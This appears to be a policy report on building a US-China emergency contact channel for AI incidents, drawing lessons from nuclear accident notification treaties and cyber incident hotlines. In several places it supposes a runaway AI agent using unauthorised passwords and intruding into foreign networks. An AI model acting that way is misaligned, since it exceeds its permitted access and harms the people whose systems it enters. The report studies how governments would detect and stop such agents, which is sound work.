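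Beijing has spoken more generally. AI Safety China reports that before the May summit Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". His remarks seem to support testing before release, but the official announcement after the summit contained no details, and China's summary of the later plans did not include the exchange Bessent described.

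CAICT has made a more concrete offer, though not specifically to the United States. At a United Nations technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, it launched an initiative inviting organisations around the world to pool their ability to evaluate models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Americans may see this as an attempt to put China at the centre of global testing, which would be the reverse of Cai's complaint. But a Chinese institution with testing experts has now publicly asked for foreign partners.

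CAISI could answer without joining the initiative, for example by proposing that each side choose one model that anyone can download and write ten harmless tasks for an agent. Both sides would then run all twenty tasks on both models in the same week. Their scores would almost certainly differ, and the teams would have to call each other to find out why.

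## Nuclear accident contacts: round-the-clock desks and regular drills

Evaluators who had compared test scores might well call each other in an emergency, but they would have no duty to answer. Most governments have accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, each keeps a contact point open day and night. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly tests whether these contact points respond.

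### What Chernobyl revealed about late warning

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden. Its managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent workers home. When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about an accident, Soviet officials at first denied knowing of one. The Soviet government announced the accident at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

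Governments adopted the convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident, and it came into force a month later. NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan all belong. The negotiators could move quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and could run the system. No international body that tests frontier AI models has both the United States and China as members.

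The convention covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material and that could affect another country's safety. The official text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) requires the state responsible to "forthwith notify" the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lists the covered activities, from reactors "wherever located" to radioactive power sources in spacecraft. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but the five recognised nuclear powers said at the time that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

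The treaty does not define how many hours "forthwith" allows or how much radiation counts as significant for another country. Governments signed anyway and left the details to manuals. The AI incident channel, which still has no published threshold for an alert, could start the same way, but the treaty's vague wording later caused problems.

### Who answers, who knows and who passes it on

The IAEA system divides the work among three desks, so no single person has to be awake, expert and in charge.

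The *national warning point* answers at all hours. It can be a police or civil protection control room that already has night staff. The person on duty needs only to recognise the message, confirm its arrival and alert the right people, and does not need to understand reactors.

The *competent authority*, usually the nuclear regulator, can check the facts and state them officially. A country may name one authority for accidents at home and another for accidents abroad, since inspecting a damaged reactor and advising travellers are different jobs.

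The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre connects the national desks. It has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. This is a small office for a system covering most of the world, and an AI desk serving two countries could probably manage with far fewer people if it had a similar standby list.

Article 7 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text published by BNRA, Bulgaria's nuclear regulator) also requires the IAEA to keep an up-to-date list of these contacts and give it to governments. The IAEA says it shares the details only with governments and relevant organisations so that the channels stay free for emergencies. OpenAI's warning to Australia, by contrast, went to an inbox open to the public.

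Unlike the duty desk in the invented AI emergency, the nuclear system has a generalist receive messages before they reach the diplomat and the researcher. This should make the desk cheaper to run, because the specialists can stay at home until they are needed. It also adds a handover, which can fail if the generalist does not recognise what a message is about.

### One notification, from the plant to a foreign government

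Suppose a reactor loses its cooling at 02:00 and may release radiation across a border. A warning would travel roughly like this:

1. *The plant.* Operators compare their instrument readings with a prepared list and declare an emergency of a certain class, up to "general emergency". American rules have long given them 15 minutes to do this once the readings are available, another 15 to warn state and local authorities, and at most an hour from the declaration to tell the federal regulator.
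2. *The competent authority.* The regulator checks the report and fills in a standard form. The convention says what other countries need to know: the time, place and nature of the accident, its assumed cause, the likely release, the weather, any radiation measurements, and what the authorities are doing to protect people nearby.
3. *The secure website.* The regulator submits the form through the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), which only registered users can enter. It can fall back on telephone or fax.
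4. *The IAEA centre.* A duty officer confirms with the competent authority that the message is genuine, then publishes it on USIE and alerts the other countries.
5. *The foreign government.* Its warning point acknowledges the alert and wakes its own competent authority, which reads the form and advises ministers.
6. *Afterwards.* The first state sends updates and answers questions. Others can share radiation readings through a second IAEA system, or offer experts and equipment if the first state asks for help.

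A regulator enters an *assumed* cause on the form, so it can send the form before anyone knows what went wrong. With a similar form and a duty to send updates, OpenAI would have had little reason to delay its warning to Australia until it had a full account.

The emergency classes are just as useful. Engineers decided years earlier which readings call for which declaration, so an operator does not have to interpret a treaty in the middle of the night. An AI company could prepare similar triggers, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it or sending commands to a machine outside its test environment.

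### How the exercises work, level by level

The IAEA calls its drills Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, and runs them at three levels.

ConvEx-1 tests whether countries can respond to an IAEA alert at any hour. Each country's competent authority has to contact the Vienna centre within a set time. Staff also confirm the registered contact details during the test, which should catch any number that has stopped working since the last test.

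The specialists practise in ConvEx-2 exercises. In one version, competent authorities fill in the reporting forms for an imagined accident. In others, they practise asking for help or work through an accident with effects abroad. Between July 2024 and June 2025, South Korea, Malawi, the United States and Slovenia hosted exercises on assessing an accident and predicting its course, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). Pakistan and Chile hosted other kinds. Another ConvEx-2 exercise, which the IAEA ran with Belgium's crisis centre, concerned public communication after an imagined accident at the Tihange plant. Representatives of 28 countries took part, and the problems they had to consider included false claims and manipulated images.

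ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise, held every three to five years, in which dozens of countries respond to one simulated accident for a day or more. The 2017 exercise, set in Hungary, involved 82 countries and began at 4.30 a.m., according to PreventionWeb. Starting that early tests whether the night staff know what to do.

The ConvEx levels match the three tests fairly closely. ConvEx-1 shows whether a contact is reachable. The ConvEx-2 assessment exercises test technical fluency, and ConvEx-3 starts to test authority because officials have to make decisions while new information arrives. The test calls on the US-China defence link all tested only whether the contact was reachable.

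The IAEA ran 13 exercises in the year to June 2025. Governments and IAEA staff also used a practice copy of USIE for more than 28 exercises, while the real site carried reports of 35 events. Contacts therefore practise nearly as often as they use the system for real events. No accident that year is known to have sent dangerous radiation across a border, so governments must have reported nearly all of those events without a strict duty to do so. A US-China AI desk might benefit from the same habit, since people who exchange minor reports every month or so will find it less strange to send a serious one.

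### How often do people answer?

The IAEA regularly tests the emergency channels, evaluates the results and shares the analysis, but its 2025 safety report does not include the share of countries that replied or how long they took. The nuclear system is clearly better rehearsed than any AI contact, but this is a serious gap in the evidence because outsiders cannot tell from the report how many countries answer on time.

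Publishing an overall response rate without naming countries would avoid most of the embarrassment of publishing each country's results. A government that fears embarrassment might refuse to take part, and a published list of desks that do not answer at night would interest anyone planning sabotage. But keeping all the figures private would also protect governments that never fix the problem.

Even a good rate for one desk can be misleading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four links works 95 per cent of the time: plant to regulator, regulator to IAEA, IAEA to foreign warning point, and warning point to its own experts. If failures are independent, the chance that the whole chain works is

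0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

so nearly one warning in five would be late or lost. ConvEx-1 checks the links between the IAEA and governments, not the one between the plant and its regulator. For AI, the equivalent first link, from company to government, was by far the slowest in the Medicare case. A communication check between Washington and Beijing would miss it entirely unless a company took part.

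### The full-scale exercise of June 2025

The latest ConvEx-3 began on 24 June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at the Cernavodă nuclear plant in Romania. BAPETEN, Indonesia's nuclear regulator, says that in the scenario an earthquake damaged the plant. The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) reports that more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part over 36 hours.

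Participants practised different tasks depending on their distance from the simulated accident. Bulgaria and Moldova, which border Romania, coordinated their protective measures so that people on either side of a border would not get conflicting instructions. Field teams from eight countries, including the United States, measured radiation in Romania as they would after a request for help. Indonesia was in no danger from the simulated cloud, but its regulator used the exercise to train staff on USIE and to prepare advice for citizens and businesses. The NEA, a nuclear agency of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed what governments outside the accident country decided.

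The organisers also added physical security problems and cyber threats to the simulated accident, and used a social media simulator to test how officials informed the public. The security problems made the exercise more like an AI emergency, because participants had to consider that somebody might have caused or worsened the damage on purpose. An exercise in which a neighbouring government was the suspect would be even more similar, but few governments would volunteer for that role.

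The IAEA declared the exercise a success on the day it ended, before collecting participants' feedback. It promised a final report on good practices and weaknesses to guide a conference in Riyadh that December. Neither the closing announcement nor the safety report a month later describes how quickly countries replied, which forms they got wrong or where their advice conflicted. The exercise is therefore good evidence that dozens of governments, including some that distrust each other, will practise together, but weak evidence of how well they would perform in a real emergency.

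The 36-hour duration may be the most useful detail for AI. The people who take the first call will have gone home by the end, so each desk has to hand the problem to a new shift without losing track of what it has promised. If Country B asks to be called back at a fixed hour, that hour could easily fall just after a shift change.

### When the state denies it

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance rarely found in the air. The IAEA asked governments whether anything on their territory could explain it, and none reported an accident. French scientists calculated that the source was probably between the Volga and the Urals. In November the Russian weather service confirmed very high readings near Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak,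 denied any accident there, and Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite burning up. In 2019 a large international team led by the French scientist Olivier Masson concluded that Mayak was the most likely source, but Russia has never accepted this.

More drills would not have helped. Russia had a contact point, expert staff and officials who could speak for the state. Someone in Moscow with the expertise and authority to respond could have answered the call and still given a false answer, or a sincere one based on what Mayak had chosen to report.

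The treaty's vague threshold may have made denial easier. The concentrations over most of Europe were far too low to harm anyone, so even a government that knew about a leak could argue that it had no "significance" for other countries and therefore didn't have to be reported. Letting the notifying state judge the threshold works well for catastrophes, but it makes it easy to avoid reporting smaller incidents that would embarrass the government. An AI channel would have the same weakness if it asked each government to report only incidents that it considered serious. This is a further reason to tie the duty to report to an agent's entry into the other country's systems.

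Other countries exposed the ruthenium release through their own measurements, without depending on Russia's word. They compared more than a thousand readings with weather records and worked backwards to the source. Victims of a runaway AI agent could do something similar by pooling their network records, which might show the same stolen password or odd sequence of commands in several countries. But an agent can route its traffic through rented computers anywhere, so tracing it would be much less reliable than tracing a release from weather records.

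War also tested the system when Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. Ukraine's regulator then had trouble contacting the plant's staff, who needed a Russian commander's approval for their decisions. The regulator kept reporting to the IAEA, which has stationed its own experts at the plant since September 2022. USIE carried more than 220 posts about Ukraine in the year to June 2025. Information kept moving through an intermediary even though the two countries were at war, whereas the US-China defence link failed to keep it moving after a visit to Taiwan. But the official contact no longer controlled the plant it was reporting on, a problem that round-the-clock staffing cannot fix.

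### How far the comparison with AI holds

The organisation of the desks transfers to AI more easily than the conditions that make them effective.

| | Nuclear accident | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Usually a fixed site that the government knows | Computers that may be in several countries |
| Detection from abroad | Instruments measure the radiation itself | Victims see damage, but its source may be hidden |
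| Who holds the evidence | A licensed operator, under a regulator with powers to inspect it | A company that may have no duty to share its logs that night |
| Trigger for a warning | An emergency class declared at the plant | Nothing the two governments have published |
| First suspicion | An accident | Possibly an attack |

The nuclear system's largest advantage is probably that its operators are licensed. An operator that hides an emergency can lose its licence, and the regulator often has inspectors who know the plant. Reporting deadlines are also far shorter. An American nuclear plant has one hour to report an emergency, while a 2025 California law gave AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If states copied the nuclear system's international contact desks without its domestic licensing, inspection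 and reporting rules, the staff would answer promptly but have no information to share.

The nuclear form has no box for whether the government caused the accident on purpose, because neighbours rarely suspect that. Country B might well suspect that an AI intrusion was deliberate, so a competent authority for AI would need a faster route to the security services than a nuclear regulator normally has. The form would also need a line identifying who in government had confirmed that the intrusion was unauthorised.

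At least one of these differences favours an AI contact system. A company may be able to stop an AI agent in minutes if the call reaches the right engineer, whereas nobody can stop a radioactive cloud after its release. A quick warning could therefore prevent more of the harm, which strengthens the case for a desk staffed overnight, even if it works less reliably than its nuclear equivalent.

A dispute in June 2021 shows how a private company that knows about a reactor problem can depend on rival governments for the authority to address it. Fuel rods had leaked inside a reactor at Taishan in southern China. Framatome, the French company that helped run the plant, wanted advice that depended on American technology, but the Chinese operator's parent company was under US trade restrictions. Framatome therefore asked the US Energy Department for permission to share the technology, and CNN reported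 that the company warned in its letter of an "imminent radiological threat". American officials did not think the plant had reached a crisis. Chinese officials said that about five of more than 60,000 rods had been damaged and that no radiation had leaked outside. The IAEA, after contacting its Chinese counterpart, said it had no sign of a radiological incident.

The nuclear contacts worked in that case to the extent that the IAEA asked China and got an answer within days. But the US government first learned of the problem through an export application, and the engineers who could help needed a licence before they could speak freely. An AI company's engineers might face the same restriction.

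The IAEA's role as a hub would be harder to copy. The convention lets a government warn a rival through the IAEA instead of calling it directly, which may be easier for officials who fear looking too friendly. The IAEA can also check that a message is genuine. But an intermediary adds a step, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to send details of an unreleased model to an international office. An intermediary for AI incidents could carry only the first short notice and the name of the desk to call, and the two governments could then discuss the logs directly.

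The two governments could try the desks before settling any of this. Each would name a warning point with night staff, plus an official and an evaluator on standby. Once a month, at a randomly chosen hour, one side would send a short form about a fictional AI agent. The other would have 30 minutes to acknowledge it and two hours to return the form, stating which company it would call, who could order the agent stopped, and when it would call back. Every third test would also require reaching an engineer at a real company by phone.

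## Cyber incident contacts: national directories and direct lines

A break-in at a hospital's computer network resembles an AI emergency more than a reactor accident does, because its source and motive may be unclear and private companies often hold the evidence. At a July 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate warned that uncertainty about an incident's origin, intention or scale can raise tensions between states, and that without reliable channels a technical incident can become a political crisis.

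In a cyber case the suspected government is quite often guilty, whereas a government whose companies lose control of an AI agent may have done nothing deliberate. Cyber contacts are therefore a hard test of whether an accuser and a suspect can use the same channel.

### A directory with two contacts per country

The United Nations has run a global directory of points of contact for cyber incidents since 9 May 2024. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, dates the proposal to a 2015 UN expert report, so governments took almost nine years to open the directory. The convention on nuclear accidents took five months, but it came right after the Chernobyl explosion.

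Membership is voluntary. The directory opened with 92 states, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) puts the total at 116 in February 2025. By that October, more than 120 of the UN's 193 members had joined, according to a notice from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

Under rules the United Nations adopted in 2023, each state may name both a diplomatic and a technical contact. The diplomat tries to prevent misunderstandings and can take an incident to more senior officials. The technical contact, often the national computer emergency response team (CERT), requests and provides information or help. This is a sensible answer to the expertise-authority gap because neither contact has to do the other's job.

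However, diplomats are supposed to talk to diplomats and technicians to technicians, and the rules only encourage a country's two contacts to coordinate with each other. In the hypothetical emergency, A's technicians might tell B's technicians that the agent was a company's runaway test, while A's diplomat, who had heard nothing, told B's diplomat that A was looking into it. B would then have two answers, one more useful than the other, and no obvious way to combine them. Very small states avoid this problem without planning to. Nauru's delegate, for example, said in July 2026 that the same people there often handle cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy.

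A state that wants to ask about an incident can follow a voluntary procedure. Its contact calls or emails the other state, describes the incident and its urgency, and names a preferred channel and the agency that will handle the case. The other state answers at once if it can. Otherwise it says it will investigate, estimates when it will reply, and names its own lead agency.

Two of the rules would suit AI incidents particularly well. The first is that acknowledging a message does not mean agreeing with it, which would give a duty officer the same freedom as the text-only line Ruhl proposed. The second is that telling a state that someone is using its territory for a wrongful act does not, by itself, imply that the state is responsible. Country B could open its call to A with almost the same sentence.

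The rule that contacts may share what they receive with third parties only by mutual consent would also be an obstacle, because A's contact can do little about a runaway agent without telling the company that runs it. Unless B gave consent in its first message, A would have to call back and ask for it while the agent was still running.

### What the tests measure

The UN's disarmament office runs the directory and sends a communication check, or "ping", every six months. The rules allow 48 hours for a reply, although Dominioni says the office asked for one within 24 hours in the first check, in June 2024. If a government doesn't reply, the office tries to reach it another way and encourages it to update its details.

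A 48-hour check finds dead addresses but shows little about how soon someone would read an urgent message. Staff at Services Australia found OpenAI's warning about Medicare after 35 and a half hours, in an inbox they checked once a day. That inbox would have passed the check. UNIDIR (2023) surveyed existing contact directories and found that a few of the offices running them measure how long each contact takes to respond. Publishing the median response time would show whether the system could be of any use overnight.

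The first simulation exercise took place on 10 and 11 March and 17 and 18 March 2025, partly online. It was meant to let officials practise using the directory and learn how the two kinds of contact differ. The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), from the working group that created the directory, gives the dates and organisers but does not state how well the participants did or how many contacts had answered the pings. The report calls for regular exercises, and at the July meeting Canada was still supporting plans for a second one in the autumn of 2026. That pace is slow compared with the IAEA's 13 nuclear exercises in a single year.

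Governments have also not agreed on a standard message. The UN offered an example in March 2025, and Dominioni lists a common template as unresolved. Côte d'Ivoire wants one that is easy to use in an emergency and does not slow anyone down. A form with five or six optional fields would probably meet those requirements.

For AI, the directory's most serious omission is companies. Some delegations suggested dedicated contacts for the private sector, but others, including China and the United States, were wary. Their caution was understandable, since a company that could raise an alarm with a foreign state might embarrass its own government. But without companies, the directory has no link to the people who can read an AI agent's logs.

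### Disagreements over good faith in 2026

The directory now belongs to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN body on digital security that first met in March 2026. Its first full debate ran from 20 to 24 July, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). Two groups on protecting critical infrastructure, one of them focused on new threats and technologies, were due to start work in December. Several delegations wanted the body to avoid repeating AI discussions held elsewhere in the UN, so it is unlikely to set up an AI incident contact soon.

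Many delegates in July praised the directory and then asked others to use it responsibly. Australia said nobody should treat it as a way of "overwhelming national points of contact". Kiribati pointed out that every message takes time from the small team that defends its networks, and South Korea warned against exploiting the directory for unintended purposes. None of them named a particular state.

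According to the United Nations transcript of 22 July, Britain also said a state might decide not to use the directory if an attack was clearly part of another government's deliberate campaign. This comes close to describing the main weakness of such contacts. Britain added that the directory does not limit a state's right to blame another in public.

Russia, by contrast, paid for UNIDIR's October 2025 event on improving the directory, and in July it pressed for binding agreements on information security and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Governments that Russia has hacked may doubt its sincerity, but its motives do not make the directory less useful to others.

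Argentina made the most practical criticism, that replying to pings is not enough if states lack the confidence to use the contacts during an incident. There is little public evidence that states do use them then. Tonga said existing relationships helped it get rapid assistance in 2025 after an attack on its health system, and later let it name the culprit jointly with Australia and New Zealand. But these were friendly neighbours whose technicians already worked together in a Pacific network.

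### Three links between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on a more elaborate arrangement between rivals. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links:

- *Technicians.* The two national CERTs would regularly exchange technical signs of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
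- *Duty officers.* Either government could send formal questions about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, at the State Department in Washington and the Defence Ministry in Moscow. The two countries had agreed on these centres in 1987 to exchange arms control messages, and staff were on duty around the clock.
- *Senior officials.* The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a secure voice line for a crisis.

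Each link met a different one of the three tests. The CERTs were technically fluent, the risk reduction centres were reachable, and the officials on the voice line were fairly authoritative. Using the nuclear centres was especially clever because it assigned cyber incidents to a desk that already had night staff and a reason to stay open. A working group was to assess new threats and propose further measures. According to the White House, it met, discussed how the links were working and agreed to meet on a regular schedule.

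On 31 October 2016, the United States used the nuclear centres to send Russia a message about a cyber incident, apparently for the first time. Earlier that month it had publicly accused Russia of hacking American political organisations to interfere in the presidential election. American officials later told reporters that the message was a warning to stop. Russia replied, so the link worked, but people familiar with the exchange said that Russia asked for more information and promised to look into the matter while the hacking continued.

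Russia did not visibly disrupt the vote on 8 November. The warning may have helped, or Russia may never have planned to go further, and public evidence does not show which. On 29 December Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions.

The episode is a weak test of what an AI contact would do, because Washington had already decided who was responsible and was sending a warning, whereas country B would be asking for information it did not have. It does show that a reachable contact can deliver a message and a reply without bringing the two governments closer to agreement.

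The three parts of the arrangement fared differently. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Washington suspended the commission to which the working group belonged. In 2018, the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, which left the American end of the voice line without its named official. The nuclear link survived both events and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2024, the Pentagon said Russia had used the link to give brief notice before firing a new type of missile at a Ukrainian city.

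American and Russian experts resumed talks on cybercrime after a summit in June 2021. The following January, Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang that had attacked American companies. The talks ended within weeks, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Such contacts can evidently lead to action against criminals whom neither government wants to defend, but this success does not protect them from a larger conflict between the governments.

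### A working group and a hotline with Beijing

The United States and China announced a cyber working group in April 2013, and it first met that July. American officials wanted to discuss the theft of company secrets by Chinese hackers. Chinese officials could respond by pointing to American spying, because Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just revealed its scale.

On 19 May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Beijing called the charges fabricated and immediately suspended the US-China cyber working group, which never resumed. This suspension is more worrying for AI than the loss of military contacts in disputes over Taiwan, because the dispute was about the subject the group was set up to discuss. An AI group would face the same danger if American prosecutors charged Chinese engineers with stealing a model.

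Presidents Obama and Xi tried again in September 2015. They promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, and they set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that was to meet twice a year. They also agreed on a hotline with the narrow purpose of letting officials escalate one country's request for help with a cybercrime case if the request ran into trouble.

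The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, agreed on guidelines for making and answering requests, and held a practice exercise. A new dialogue under President Trump met in October 2017, when both sides promised to keep the hotline and make full use of it. That dialogue did not become regular, and in December 2018 Washington accused China of breaking the 2015 promise.

There is no public record of either government using the hotline for a real incident. They may have used it quietly, since law enforcement agencies seldom publicize such calls. Or perhaps nobody needed it, because ordinary requests either succeeded or failed for reasons that a call could not change. This second explanation is plausible because the hotline was designed for chasing delayed police requests, which makes it of little use to a government wondering whether it is under attack.

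By Dominioni's count, China has since spoken on confidence-building 20 times in the UN working group of 2021 to 2025, more than any other delegation. The United States spoke nine times. These counts don't show whether either country's duty officer would answer, but China at least has diplomats who know the arguments well.

### Can the accused use the channel to deny and delay?

The October 2016 exchange is good evidence for an old objection to these channels. A guilty government can deny everything, ask for more proof, and promise an investigation it never means to finish, while the victim waits. By sending proof, the victim may also show the attacker what it has detected and help it hide the rest of its activity.

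Britain is right to argue at the UN that a victim does not have to wait before protecting itself. B could say in its first message that the inquiry does not delay any measures to protect its hospitals. B can also limit what it reveals. To find the agent, A needs to know the addresses of the affected machines and when the intrusion happened, but not how B's technicians noticed it.

B should also ask for something it can check, such as an end to the traffic by a stated time. How much it learns from the result depends heavily on whether A has practised. Suppose B begins by thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely, and asks A to stop the agent within four hours. If A ordered the attack, assume there is a 20 per cent chance that it stops in time. If the intrusion was an accident, a rehearsed desk succeeds 80 per cent of the time and an unrehearsed one only 25 per cent. These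 figures are invented. When the agent stops on time and the desk has rehearsed, the chance that it was an accident is

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20) = 80 per cent

The same calculation gives the other results:

| A's desk | Chance of an accident if the agent stops on time | Chance of an accident if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed | 80% | 20% |
| Unrehearsed | 56% | 48% |

If A's desk is unrehearsed, a delay tells B almost nothing about whether A is guilty, because an innocent government that cannot find the right engineer looks much like a guilty one that is stalling. This makes delay attractive to an attacker. If both sides know from monthly drills that A's desk can usually stop an agent in four hours, a long delay starts to count as evidence against A.

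This reply has limits, because an attacker that already has what it wanted can stop on time and look innocent, and a real emergency may be harder than any drill. B should treat a prompt stop as a reason to hold off retaliation for a few more hours while its own technicians keep looking for signs of intent. The objection is a good reason not to rely on the channel alone. The channel is still worth having, because refusing to ask would not have made Russia stop in 2016 and would deprive an innocent government of its best chance to explain itself.

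### What a standing technical working group needs

A standing working group has fixed members and a regular schedule, and keeps working between summits. It would prepare the contacts and keep them in practice, so that duty officers don't have to invent a procedure during an emergency. The cyber cases suggest six requirements, and no case met all of them.

| Requirement | UN directory | US-Russia, 2013 | US-China group, 2013 | US-China dialogue and hotline, 2015 |
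|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Prevent misunderstandings and help with serious incidents | Assess threats and propose joint measures | Discuss cyber disputes in general | Handle requests about cybercrime |
| Named deputies | None required, but a state may name an office instead of a person | Night staff at the nuclear centres; none public for the voice line | None public | None public |
| Schedule | Pings every six months and regular UN meetings | Agreed, but lost in 2014 | Lost after less than a year | Twice a year, until 2017 |
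| Message templates | Voluntary steps; no agreed template | None public for cyber incidents | None public | Guidelines for requests |
| Rehearsals | One simulation by July 2026 | None public | None public | A practice exercise in 2016 |
| Rule for continuing through disputes | None | None | None | None |

The *mandate* should cover live incidents and state that the group does not decide who is to blame. The 2013 group with China had a broad subject and no urgent task, so Beijing lost little by suspending it. A mandate can also start small. Dominioni found that governments resisted standalone proposals for exercises and tests, but accepted them more easily as ways to make an agreed directory work. Washington and Beijing could begin with a list of contacts for the AI incident channel and add drills later.

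*Named deputies* guard against the loss of a contact, such as the American official on the voice line. Each side should name an office as well as a person, and at least one deputy should be a career official. For AI, the list should include an evaluator and someone who can reach the companies, since the UN directory does not provide for either.

The schedule should not depend on summits or a wider political dialogue, because both American groups of 2013 belonged to larger arrangements between governments. A monthly call between technical staff would be enough, even if there was little to discuss. Nauru's delegate said that technicians in the Pacific network had built trust through routine weekly contact.

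Message templates should separate what the sender knows from what it suspects, and record whether the receiver may pass the message to a company. Rehearsals should measure how long a message takes to get from the sender to an engineer.

The *rule for continuing* is the hardest to get and was missing in every case. It should bar both sides from closing the channel over sanctions, criminal charges or public accusations, including accusations about AI. A government could still break the rule, and both Washington and Beijing have walked out of a cyber group, so the two sides would be wise to agree in advance on what may stop. Either side could cancel meetings to show anger, but duty desk staff would keep answering test messages, just as the nuclear centres kept working after the US-Russia cyber group ended.
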